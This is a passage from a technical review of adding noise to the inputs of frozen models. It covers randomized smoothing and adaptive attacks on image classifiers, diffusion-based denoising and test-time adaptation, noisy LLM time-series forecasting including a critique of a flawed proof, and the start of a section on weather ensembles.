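Setting α = 1 gives plain averaging, and α = 1.4 overshoots by 40%. At α = 1.4, accuracy without the gate was 55.2% on clean images and 73.9% on attacked ones. With the gate, it was 72.9% and 72.6%.

Averaging clean and attacked accuracy amounts to assuming that half of all images are attacked, which few users would expect. Adding noise to every image gives higher accuracy than adding none only if attackers have altered more than about 15% of the images. For the gated version with α = 1.4, the break-even point is about 4%. Both figures may be optimistic, because Malik and colleagues chose the threshold and noise strength based on results from the same eight datasets.

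On ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, attacked images again drifted further than unattacked ones under strong noise. So sketches and unusual renditions respond to noise more like ordinary photographs than like attacked images, which fits the idea that natural shifts cause large displacements rather than small regions of error. The evidence is weak because average drift over a dataset combines images the model classifies correctly with those it gets wrong.

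Malik and colleagues tested noise by itself only on the eight other datasets, so their results do not directly show whether it helps on unattacked images from the ImageNet variants. Indirect evidence suggests it doesn't. Gating the noisy-average defence raised the mean of clean and attacked accuracy across ImageNet and the four variants from 62.1% to 67.6%. The gate mainly spares unattacked images from the defence, and if noise had been improving accuracy on those images, sparing them should have lowered the mean. These figures pool five datasets, so noise could still help on one of them.

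### Attackers who average over the noise

Malik and colleagues, like Xing and colleagues, computed their attacks against CLIP without any defence. An attacker who knows about the noise can aim at the noisy model instead. Pinot and colleagues credit the standard technique, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), to Athalye and colleagues. At each step, the attacker draws m samples of noise and follows the average gradient

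(1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(f(x′ + εᵢ), y)

in place of the gradient at x′ alone. This steers the attack away from small pockets, where most noisy copies are still classified correctly, towards places where the model is wrong on most noisy copies.

In the toy example, suppose the input is 0.7, the correct label is A and the attacker can move the input by up to 0.35. An attacker who ignores the noise moves it to the nearest error, in the thin band at 0.45, and noise with σ = 0.25 restores the correct label on 83% of runs. An attacker who averages over the noise instead moves the input to 1.05, just past the main boundary. About 59% of noisy copies are then labeled B, so the majority vote is B. An attacker limited to a move of 0.2 could not change the vote by moving the input in either direction. The noise therefore increases the change an attacker needs, but it protects the input only if that change exceeds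 the attacker's limit.

Pinot and colleagues tested their noise-trained networks against EOT with 80 noise samples per step. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, a network with noise at σ = 0.25 kept 58.7% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for a network without noise. The attack was probably not very strong, because the undefended network would normally score close to zero. At σ = 0.16, accuracy also fell as the attack got longer, from 72.0% after 10 steps to 64.1% after 15 and 56.6% after 20, with no sign of levelling off. Pinot and colleagues expect weaker results against attackers who draw many more samples. On ImageNet, a network trained with noise at σ = 0.05 scored 62.5% without an attack and 6.1% under PGD, and a frozen model without noise training is at a disadvantage even to this one.

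Malik and colleagues also tested their three gated defences against an attack called EOT-PGD. The mean of clean and attacked accuracy was 70.4% to 71.0%, only slightly lower than the 71.4% to 73.2% under ordinary PGD. But they state that they generated the adversarial inputs against the base model before applying any defence, and they do not describe an attack computed through the noise or the gate. Averaging over a defence's randomness helps an attacker only if the gradients pass through the defence, so this test does not resolve the objection.

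Another of their results makes the objection more serious. Without the gate, the overshooting defence was far more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones (73.9% against 55.2%). This is probably because an attack on the undefended model pushes the features a long way from the correct class, and the defence reverses that push, which is absent from clean images. An attacker who knew of the defence would have no reason to leave such an obvious push in the features.

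The gate gives an informed attacker a second option, which is to make an image that is misclassified on the clean run but drifts by less than 0.85. Such an image keeps its wrong label because the defence is never applied to it. Nobody appears to have tested how hard these images are to make, but the attacker could add drift to the quantity that PGD minimises.

Malik and colleagues argue that their set-up is realistic because attackers often work from a public model and do not know which defence its users have added. The 60.5% is a fair estimate for that case. A certified radius would also hold against informed attackers, but at σ = 0.12 it cannot exceed about 0.46, even if 100,000 runs all give the same label. The attacks in these experiments can move an image 13 times that distance.

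## Removing the noise before the model sees it

A frozen classifier that fails on noisy images may still recognise them once the noise is removed. The user adds noise as before, passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, a separate model that estimates the original image, and runs the unchanged classifier on the result. Salman, Sun and colleagues proposed this in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) as a way to get a certified radius without retraining the classifier. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the model it certifies, so it also holds for a denoiser and a classifier treated as one model.

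### The same classifier with and without a denoiser

Salman and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without noise, which classifies about 76% of clean images correctly. The table gives its accuracy after a majority vote over 10,000 noisy runs, counting abstentions as errors. Salman and colleagues list these figures by certified radius, and the noise levels in the table are inferred from those radii.

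| Noise level (σ) | No denoiser | Denoiser trained with stand-in classifiers | Denoiser trained with this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 49% | 69% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 34% | 38% |

At σ = 0.25, the denoiser recovers about three quarters of the lost accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, it also raises the share of images with a correct and certified label from 4% to 33%, though a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reaches 52%.

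Some standard classifiers handle noisy images much better than others without denoising, so a denoiser can improve their accuracy far less. In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) tested two frozen networks on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50 classified 5.7% of images correctly, while a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, classified 51.8% correctly.

### Training the denoiser

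The usual way to train a denoiser is to add noise to clean images and minimise the squared difference between the denoiser's output and the original. This teaches the denoiser to output an average of the possible originals. If a noisy patch could equally well have come from a dark stripe or a light one, the output with the lowest expected error is grey. These averages look blurry, unlike the sharp photographs the classifier was trained on. Squared error also weights every pixel equally, whether or not the classifier relies on it.

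Salman and colleagues therefore added a second objective, the stability loss:

loss = cross-entropy between F(D(x + δ)) and f(x)

Here D is the denoiser, δ the noise, F the classifier's probabilities and f(x) the label from the clean run. The loss is high only when the denoised image moves the classifier away from its answer on the clean image. Gradients pass through the classifier during training, but its parameters stay fixed. On ImageNet, denoisers trained first on squared error and then on the stability loss certified more images than denoisers trained on squared error alone, for all three ResNets tested. Their images looked worse, including an elephant with strange artefacts, but the artefacts evidently affected the classifier less than blur did.

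The stability loss trains the denoiser to reproduce the classifier's own answers, including its mistakes, so even a perfect denoiser would only match the clean run's accuracy on ordinary images. Training on the correct labels instead gave about the same results.

An API customer cannot pass gradients through the model, so Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers with stand-in classifiers whose parameters they had. When the stand-ins were smaller ResNets, the target classifier had a certified correct label on 31% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% when the denoiser was trained with the target classifier itself. They also tested denoisers in front of four commercial image services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 images and 100 noisy runs per image at σ = 0.25. On all four, more images could be certified with a denoiser than with noise alone. With so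 few runs per image, no certified radius could exceed about 0.37.

### Using a ready-made diffusion model

Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model instead. Diffusion models generate images by reversing a gradual addition of noise, and they learn to do this at many noise levels. Their training images have the form

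xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. Randomized smoothing produces x + σε instead. Multiplying that by √ᾱ gives the diffusion form exactly when

σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ

The whole procedure for one noisy run is short:

1. Find the step t whose ᾱ satisfies this equation.
2. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the image and multiply the result by √ᾱ.
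3. Run the diffusion model once to get ε̂, its estimate of the noise, and compute the denoised image x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱ) · ε̂)/√ᾱ.
4. Run the frozen classifier on x̂.

For σ = 0.5, the equation gives ᾱ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The user multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, or 0.894, which reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.447. This equals √0.2, the noise level the diffusion model was trained on at ᾱ = 0.8.

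Diffusion models generally take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5 refers to the usual scale, the noise is 1.0 on the diffusion model's scale and the right ᾱ is 0.5, not 0.8. Any radius computed on the wider scale must be halved to convert it to the usual one. Using the wrong step can greatly reduce accuracy, because a denoiser may work only at noise levels it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 only with noise of 0.25. A frozen classifier got 79.0% of the denoised images right at that noise level and 16.2% at 0.5.

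*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* denoises images before passing them to a frozen classifier, which scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet images. After noise and denoising, accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. The method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method of any kind and 41% for the best earlier denoiser for an off-the-shelf classifier. At a radius of 3, it did worse than classifiers trained on noise, certifying 13.1% of images against as much as 23.4%. The method needs no extra training, but inference is slow. The pipeline took 1.5 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, so the 10,000 runs behind one certificate would take about four hours.

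Accuracy depended on both the denoiser and the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a frozen classifier labeled 72.3% of images correctly after the standard diffusion model had denoised them, but only 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level. Two classifiers that scored 97.9% and 95.2% on clean images scored 77.0% and 65.8% after noise and denoising, so the gap between them grew from 2.7 to 11.2 points.

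### One step or many

Carlini and colleagues used a single step of the diffusion model, although these models normally generate images in hundreds of steps. One step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The full sequence gives a sharper one, but each step adds a little fresh noise, which destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with plausible detail. At σ = 1.0, some images from the full sequence were photorealistic but showed something different from the original.

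The fresh noise seems to be a large part of the problem. A sampler that takes several steps without adding noise raised the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it raised a stronger classifier's accuracy by only 3.2 points. The sampler ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, so certifying an image with it would take far more compute. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes another approach, DensePure, which repeats the random multi-step process several times and takes a majority vote over the results.

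Even a single step leaves errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, substitute the noisy image into the formula for x̂ and get

x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

The classifier therefore receives the original image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. In their test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between originals and denoised copies grew steadily with σ, so denoising introduces its own distribution shift. Hedayatnia and colleagues address this by training the classifier on the worst such errors, which is not possible with a frozen model.

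### Denoising corrupted images

The same pipeline can be applied to images that weather, blur or a poor camera has already damaged, in the hope that a denoiser trained on clean images will bring them closer to clean ones. This use has no robustness certificate, so accuracy on the damaged images is the only test.

*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents Diffusion-Driven Adaptation, which updates the input and leaves both the classifier and the diffusion model fixed. The method adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and removes it over many steps. After each step, it nudges the image so that its broad structure matches the input's. It compares only broad structure by shrinking both images by a factor of four and enlarging them again, which discards fine detail. It then runs the classifier on the original and cleaned images and averages the two sets of probabilities.

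Gao and colleagues tested five frozen classifiers on ImageNet-C at its worst severity. The table shows accuracy for three of them.

| Frozen classifier | Clean run | Denoised image only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

Denoising alone lowered the accuracy of the strongest classifier, ConvNeXt-B. Averaging the two runs still helped, presumably because they made different mistakes. Guiding the denoising with the input also mattered. DiffPure, a defence against adversarial attacks, adds and removes noise without this guidance, and it cut the ResNet-50's accuracy to 16.8% and a small ConvNeXt's from 39.3% to 28.8%.

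Sastry and colleagues propose a faster variant, DiffAug-Ensemble, which makes nine copies of the image at increasing noise levels, denoises each in a single step, and averages the classifier's probabilities over these copies and the original. It took 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.75 for Diffusion-Driven Adaptation on the same hardware. They also ran both methods on ordinary ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, the closest these tests come to a natural shift. The table shows results for two frozen classifiers with standard training. The Diffusion-Driven Adaptation results include the final averaging.

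| Classifier and images | Clean run | Diffusion-Driven Adaptation | DiffAug-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 76.2% | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C (worst severity) | 17.9% | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary ImageNet | 83.7% | 81.7% | 80.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C (worst severity) | 50.8% | 52.9% | 48.3% |
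| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-R | 53.6% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

The faster method is competitive only for the weaker classifier. Sastry and colleagues report better results when they use it with classifiers they trained on denoised images, but these are no longer the original frozen models. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 gained about two points and the transformer gained almost nothing.

Both methods lose accuracy on uncorrupted images, so whether they help overall depends on how many images are corrupted. For the ResNet-50, Diffusion-Driven Adaptation raises overall accuracy once more than about 12% of images are as badly corrupted as those in the test, and DiffAug-Ensemble does so above about 34%. For the transformer, the threshold for Diffusion-Driven Adaptation is about 48%, and DiffAug-Ensemble doesn't raise overall accuracy at any percentage.

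### How noise hides a corruption

The added noise and the denoiser have different jobs, and a simple model separates them. Suppose some feature of clean images, such as the darkness of a patch, varies around its mean with standard deviation s, and the user adds noise of standard deviation σ to it. If both are Gaussian, the best estimate of the original feature keeps only a fraction of its observed distance from the mean:

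k = s²/(s² + σ²)

A corruption that shifts the feature by c shifts the estimate by k · c. If k is small, the estimate depends mostly on what clean images usually look like and little on the damaged image.

If fine texture varies by s = 0.05 from pixel to pixel and σ = 0.25, then k is 0.04, and denoising removes 96% of both the genuine texture and any corruption in it. A real denoiser does better than this model by using the surrounding picture. It has learned from many clean images how fur or brickwork continues, and it uses that knowledge to rebuild the texture. The frozen classifier cannot supply this knowledge itself. The added noise contains no information about the image, but it erases damaged detail that the denoiser would otherwise preserve.

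Fog is harder to remove because it changes the brightness of whole regions, and random noise largely cancels over a region. Across a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, noise with a σ of 0.25 shifts the average by only about 0.016. If patch brightness varies by 0.2 among clean images, k is 0.99 and almost all of the fog survives. Halving the fog would take a σ of 3.2, which would obscure the image. Diffusion-Driven Adaptation also struggles with fog because its nudging is designed to preserve broad structure, including the fog.

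The results by corruption type fit this account. The table shows accuracy at the worst severity of ImageNet-C in tests by Sastry and colleagues, first for the clean run and then for DiffAug-Ensemble.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.7% → 26.6% | 51.8% → 54.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 14.3% → 36.5% | 35.2% → 50.4% |
| Glass blur | 8.2% → 18.9% | 19.7% → 38.0% |
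| Defocus blur | 15.0% → 11.8% | 37.1% → 29.2% |
| Low contrast | 4.2% → 1.6% | 56.8% → 18.9% |

Elastic distortion and glass blur rearrange pixels locally, and added noise can hide these changes. Defocus blur has already removed the fine detail, and one-step denoising probably blurs the image further. Low contrast is the worst case because the noise first covers the faint differences that still mark the object. The transformer lost two thirds of its accuracy on low-contrast images.

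### Where denoising fails

A denoiser can also invent detail. Gao and colleagues show an undamaged photograph of a peacock to which the diffusion model added details. A denoiser can erase real detail too. In a medical image, one trained mostly on healthy tissue may replace a small lesion with healthy tissue. Gao and colleagues also worry that a diffusion model will carry the biases of its training data into the images it cleans and may lose important or sensitive attributes of the originals. Users can at least inspect the cleaned images, which they can't do with changes to a model's parameters.

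Performance also depends on how closely the corruption resembles those the method was designed for. Gao and colleagues used the same settings on ten further corruptions, chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.4%, but two stronger classifiers lost 0.4 and 0.9 points. The best setting also varies with the corruption, so a user who doesn't know which corruption to expect can't choose it in advance. When the nudging compared pictures shrunk by a factor of eight instead of four, the ResNet-50's accuracy on elastic distortion rose from 32.3% to 41.6%, but its accuracy on shot noise fell from 48.7% to 40.4%.

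Several later methods try to avoid this compromise. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes two, FDD and FOCUS, that choose for each image which coarse and fine features should guide the denoising. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) runs several denoising paths in parallel and favours those on which the frozen classifier is most confident. It consistently beat the baseline on ImageNet-C without changing the model. However, a confident classifier may be wrong, a problem that the query-based searches in *Adapting in the Dark* also ran into. *TARO* (2026), a defence against attacks, combines the global structure recovered from strong noise with the class detail recovered from weak noise, but this slows inference.

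Other work changes what the denoiser acts on. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) denoises an image together with the output scores of a frozen classifier trained only on clean images. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) keeps an image encoder frozen and adds small trained modules to handle the noise. Denoised images still differ from the classifier's training data, and *Everything to the Synthetic* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by fine-tuning the classifier on synthetic images, so its method doesn't work for a frozen model.

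Speed remains a practical obstacle. Gao and colleagues' method took 13.5 seconds per image on an older graphics card. A faster sampler cut this to 2.4 seconds but lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 29.7% to 27.0%. For certification, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that the diffusion method still leads on ImageNet but takes about 8.5 times as long as plain randomized smoothing.

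Image size is another limitation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion models as a defence for AI agents that work from images. It reports that every such defence shrinks its input to 256 by 256 pixels or cuts it into tiles of that size. Shrinking a large image makes small print unreadable before any noise is added, and tiling multiplies the number of denoiser runs. The paper also reran two published defences on 256 ImageNet images. One scored 69.5, compared with its published 74.5, and the other scored 72.3, compared with 70.3. With so few images, differences of that size could be due to chance.

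## Forecasting with frozen models

Adding noise at inference usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy. Results in forecasting have been more encouraging, even though nobody adjusted the models' parameters for noise. In December 2025, Yin and colleagues reported that frozen language models predict time series better when the user first adds a little noise to the numbers. By then, meteorologists had been running AI weather models from randomly perturbed starting conditions for about three years. The weather results are easier to explain than the language-model ones.

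### Noise before the numbers become text

A language model can forecast a time series written as text. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote past values as strings of digits and let GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue them. The forecasts were about as good as those of models trained for the task, and sometimes better. Their method, LLMTime, depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and GPT-4 can do worse than GPT-3 partly because it splits numbers differently.

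Yin and colleagues build directly on LLMTime and add one step at the start:

1. Multiply the standard deviation of the series by a small factor α to get the noise level σ, and add random noise of that size to every value.
2. Multiply the values by a power of ten and drop any remaining decimals, so that 2.718 becomes 2718.
3. Put spaces between the digits and commas between the time steps. The spaces make the model read each digit separately.
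4. Ask the frozen model to continue the sequence, and convert the digits it returns back into numbers.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, ten times in the main experiments, and take the median forecast for each future step.

The example series is monthly milk production. Its noise-free text begins "5 1 8 , 4 7 3 , 6 0 0". The table shows the first five values without the added spaces.

| Noise factor | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
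|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 518 | 473 | 600 | 626 | 741 |
| α = 0.005 | 520 | 471 | 599 | 626 | 740 |
| α = 0.05 | 527 | 484 | 616 | 634 | 743 |

At α = 0.005, no value in the printed example changes by more than 3, so the yearly cycle stays visible even though many of the final digits change. Yin and colleagues do not try to remove the noise from the forecast, because they expect the model to ignore it.

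### The reported gains

They tested nine language models, including GPT-4, three Claude models, DeepSeek-V3 and the small open model Qwen3-4B. They left out the newest models because of cost. They mainly compared the method with LLMTime, the same procedure without the noise.

Adding noise lowered the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the forecast's misses, on all 18 benchmark series. It fell from 0.330 to 0.181 for an index of Istanbul traffic, but only from 0.115 to 0.106 for flu cases. On the five series with GPT-3.5's error listed at each noise level α, values from 0.005 to 0.02 worked best, and most of the gain was gone at 0.05.

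A language model may have seen public benchmark data during training and remember the answers. Yin and colleagues therefore built two test sets that the models could not have seen. The first contains 1,000 artificial series for each of six kinds of random curve, such as periodic or trending ones. Noise lowered GPT-3.5's MAE on these series by 7% to 17%, depending on the kind of curve. This is probably their most informative result, because it rests on many series rather than one.

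The second set contains stock-index prices from after April 2025. Adding noise lowered average MAE from 0.056 to 0.022, but two of the eight series account for more than four fifths of the difference. On one of them, 15-minute prices of the S&P 500, LLMTime's error was 0.142 and the noisy version's was 0.011, so the noise-free forecast seems to have gone badly wrong. On hourly prices of the same index, the two methods tied at 0.013.

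The version that Yin and colleagues published in July 2026 adds private data from a 5G base station. The gains on this data were small. MAE fell from 0.110 to 0.104 for the number of users and from 0.064 to 0.063 for traffic volume.

### How stable the gains are

The most complete results are for ETTh2, an hourly record of the oil temperature in an electricity transformer. The table gives each model's MAE without noise and the percentage by which noise reduced it. Negative percentages mean noise made the forecast worse.

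| Model | MAE without noise | α = 0.001 | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.186 | 23 | −2 | 11 | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.148 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 21 | 2 |
| Moonshot-V1-8k | 0.114 | 12 | 9 | 25 | −3 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.084 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.095 | 2 | 5 | 23 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.176 | 63 | 63 | 14 | −4 | 16 |
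| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.065 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| GLM-4-Air | 0.128 | 15 | 50 | 42 | 45 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.355 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

Noise helped in 42 of the 45 cases, but the size of the gain varied widely with the model and the noise level α. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 63% at α = 0.005 and lost 4% at α = 0.02, while GPT-4 lost 2% at α = 0.005 and gained 29% at α = 0.02. A user who tuned α on one of these models would learn little about the best value for the other.

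Chance explains some of this. The models choose each digit partly at random, so their forecasts differ from run to run even without noise. When Yin and colleagues compared six types of noise on ETTh2 with GPT-3.5, they listed a noise-free result beside each type. These six results should be the same, but their mean squared errors (MSE) range from 0.036 to 0.046.

The cases are also less independent than they look. For the long series, Yin and colleagues tested only the final stretch, which for ETTh2 is 96 hours of one temperature record. All 45 gains in the table therefore depend on the same 96 recorded temperatures, and if the models' forecasts tended to err in the same direction, one lucky shift would improve nearly all of them.

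The comparison of noise types gives a better estimate of the effect of noise than any single result. The average MSE is 0.042 without noise and 0.032 across the 30 noisy settings, a drop of about 23%. The headline result for ETTh2 is an MSE of 0.024, a drop of 43%.

The amount of noise also has no clear effect across those 30 settings. Averaged over the six types, the MSE is 0.030 at α = 0.001, 0.037 at 0.01 and 0.032 at 0.05. If noise worked by smoothing a gently curving function, its effect would grow with the square of α, or 2,500-fold over that range. It may be enough for the noise to change some digits, so that each forecast starts from a slightly different text and the median can avoid a mistake that one exact string of digits would trigger every time.

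### Testing the comparison

Yin and colleagues avoided comparing a median of ten noisy forecasts with a single noise-free one, which would have unfairly favored the noisy forecasts. Their appendix gives noise-free results for the same numbers of runs, combined in the same ways, and the ETTh2 figure for LLMTime in the main table matches the noise-free median of ten runs.

The size of the gain still depends heavily on those choices. At α = 0.02, noise lowers GPT-3.5's MSE on ETTh2 by 43% with the median of ten runs, 6% with fifteen and 26% with twenty. With the mean of ten runs, it raises the MSE from 0.036 to 0.037. The appendix also lists different errors for the median and the mean of a single run (0.067 and 0.055 without noise). The median and mean of one forecast are the same, so the two columns must come from separate runs or use some other definition.

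The choice of noise level is a more serious problem. The December preprint's headline tables report the best result "regardless of the noise levels applied", which amounts to choosing the noise level α on the test data. For the five series with results at every level, the best level cuts GPT-3.5's MAE by 34% on average. Choosing the level for each series from the results on the other four gives an average cut of about 22%. That is still a useful gain, but it comes from five short tests of one old model.

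In the published version, Yin and colleagues say they chose the noise level on validation data, a part of each series kept separate from the test data. As expected, the MAE gain on ETTh2 in the headline table falls from 21% to 9%. But 9 of the 18 headline entries shared by the two versions are identical. Seven of the other nine have a lower MSE than before, though LLMTime's figures for those seven did not change. A level chosen on validation data cannot beat the best level on the test data, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the language model.

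For example, the headline MSE on a series of gas-furnace measurements dropped from 0.019 to 0.002, although the appendix still gives 0.019 as the lowest value GPT-3.5 reached at any noise level. The published version also lists the MSE of the baseline, LLMTime, on an electricity series as 0.027 in one table and 0.011 in another. The second figure is impossible given the reported MAE of 0.127, because the MSE cannot be smaller than the square of the MAE, which is 0.016 here.

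None of the experiments varies the size of a distribution shift, although Yin and colleagues present noise as a remedy for it. They give each model the beginning of a series and test its forecast of the end. They do not sort the series by how much each one changes over time or how closely it resembles the model's training data. The results therefore concern forecasting accuracy in general, and noise could have helped just as much without any shift.

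### The proof

Yin and colleagues also offer a proof that noise reduces a well-trained model's error. Their Lemma 1 states that, for a forecast f, a target h and noisy input x̃,

average of [f(x̃) − h(x)] ≤ average of [f(x) − h(x)]

The lemma's inequality compares signed errors, not their size. Suppose the truth is 10 and the clean forecast is 8, an error of −2. If noise lowers the average forecast to 7, the error becomes −3, which satisfies the inequality even though the forecast is worse. Even with a sound proof, the lemma could guarantee an improvement only where the forecast is too high.

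The proof of the inequality also fails to establish a condition it needs. It relies on the second-order expansion, so the inequality holds only if the curvature of f in its input is zero or negative. Yin and colleagues argue that it is, because training has brought the model to a peak of the likelihood (the probability it gives to its training data), where the likelihood curves downward as the parameters change. They then extend this to the input "by the chain rule", but the curvature of the likelihood in the parameters does not determine the curvature of the forecast in the input.

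A model with one parameter gives a counterexample. Let the forecast be f(x) = θx², with training data that follow y = x² plus random scatter. The likelihood has a single peak near θ = 1 and curves downward there, so the model meets the lemma's definition of well trained. But the forecast curves upward everywhere as a function of x. With θ = 1, adding zero-mean noise of variance σ² to the input raises the average forecast from x² to x² + σ². The noise therefore adds an error of σ² to a forecast that had none, and the inequality fails.

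We can also see that the lemma is too strong by flipping the sign of both the data and the forecasts of a well-trained time-series model. The flipped model is just as well trained, so if the lemma held, neither model's forecast could curve upward. Each forecast is the negative of the other, so neither could curve downward either. The lemma would then apply only to models that noise cannot help on average.

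The published version keeps this argument, extends it to Laplace noise and adds a measurement on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Yin and colleagues estimated the curvature of its likelihood and found a trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) of −0.0046. The proof needs the curvature to be negative in every direction, but the sum can be slightly negative even if many of the curvatures are positive. The measurement also doesn't test the step that fails, because it concerns GPT-2's parameters.

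### Tests in which noise hurt

A few months before the preprint, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*. They added Gaussian noise to real-world series from the Monash archive and measured how LLMTime's forecasts changed. They also trained two simple linear models, each only on the series it had to continue.

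| Model | MAE, original series | MAE, Gaussian noise added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | 0.922 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 |
| LLaMA 2, 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | 0.720 | 0.778 |
| LLaMA 3, 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 |
| LLaMA 3, 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 |
| DLinear-S (linear) | 0.707 | 0.706 |
| RLinear-S (linear) | 0.718 | 0.720 |

Five of the six language models got worse, but the linear models hardly changed. GPT-4 was almost perfect on series generated from simple mathematical functions, but its error rose sharply when Park and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that converting numbers to tokens magnifies tiny differences.

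Yin and colleagues combine forecasts from ten noisy copies of the input, while Park and colleagues treat the noise as a defect in the data. But combining forecasts does not fully explain the benefit of noise, because in the preprint's appendix a single noisy forecast of ETTh2 also beat a single noise-free one at every noise level.

The data may matter more. According to Park and colleagues, the Monash series and the mathematical functions contain very little noise, unlike the benchmark that includes the transformer temperatures. A language model can copy a clean pattern digit for digit, and added noise makes the copy less accurate. It does less harm when the series is already noisy. However, the published version by Yin and colleagues reports MAE improvements of 3%, 31% and 35% on three Monash series. The two groups used different series and quite possibly very different amounts of noise.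 Nobody appears to have run both set-ups side by side.

Park and colleagues also tried the reverse, smoothing the series before the model reads it, with mixed results. A Gaussian filter lowered GPT-4o's MAE on one transformer record from 0.232 to 0.200, but a moving average raised it to 0.250. On all three datasets in this test, the linear model RLinear-S beat every language model, filtered or not. Yin and colleagues do not compare their method with a linear model, so a user who only wants a good forecast may do better with a linear fit than with either method.

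Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* that perturbations designed to mislead these models harm their forecasts far more than random noise does. Small random noise is therefore a weak test of whether a forecaster can be fooled.

### Noise on purpose-built forecasting models

Companies and universities also release large models trained on time series instead of text. In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how well three of them forecast from noisy inputs on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 test settings. They added Gaussian noise of up to 0.8 times each series' standard deviation, 40 times the maximum that Yin and colleagues recommend. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the MAE to forecasts that give a range of outcomes.

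At the highest noise level, the errors of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 rose by more than 50%, while the error of EIDOS, the model developed by Zhou and colleagues, rose by about 31%. With impulse noise, meaning sudden spikes, the errors of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 more than doubled and that of EIDOS rose by about 70%. Zhou and colleagues attribute EIDOS's smaller increases to their training method, in which the model learns to predict both the future values and its own internal summary of them.

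EIDOS is the most stable of the three, but it still trails Chronos-2 in accuracy on clean inputs, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Their test adds noise once and never combines several noisy runs, so it measures how much noise reduces accuracy in a single run, but not whether averaging could recover any of the loss.

### Weather forecasts from perturbed starting points

A weather forecast always starts from a estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that is a little wrong. Forecasters have therefore long run physics-based models from many slightly different starting points, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. They can do the same with a frozen AI model.

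*Pangu-Weather* (2022) introduced one of the first AI models to beat a leading physics-based system on standard measures. The model was trained on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and physics. It predicts the weather 24 hours ahead, and its output is fed back in to forecast further, so a week takes seven runs. Errors build up with each run. A version that predicts one hour ahead needed 168 runs to forecast a week, and the result was much worse.

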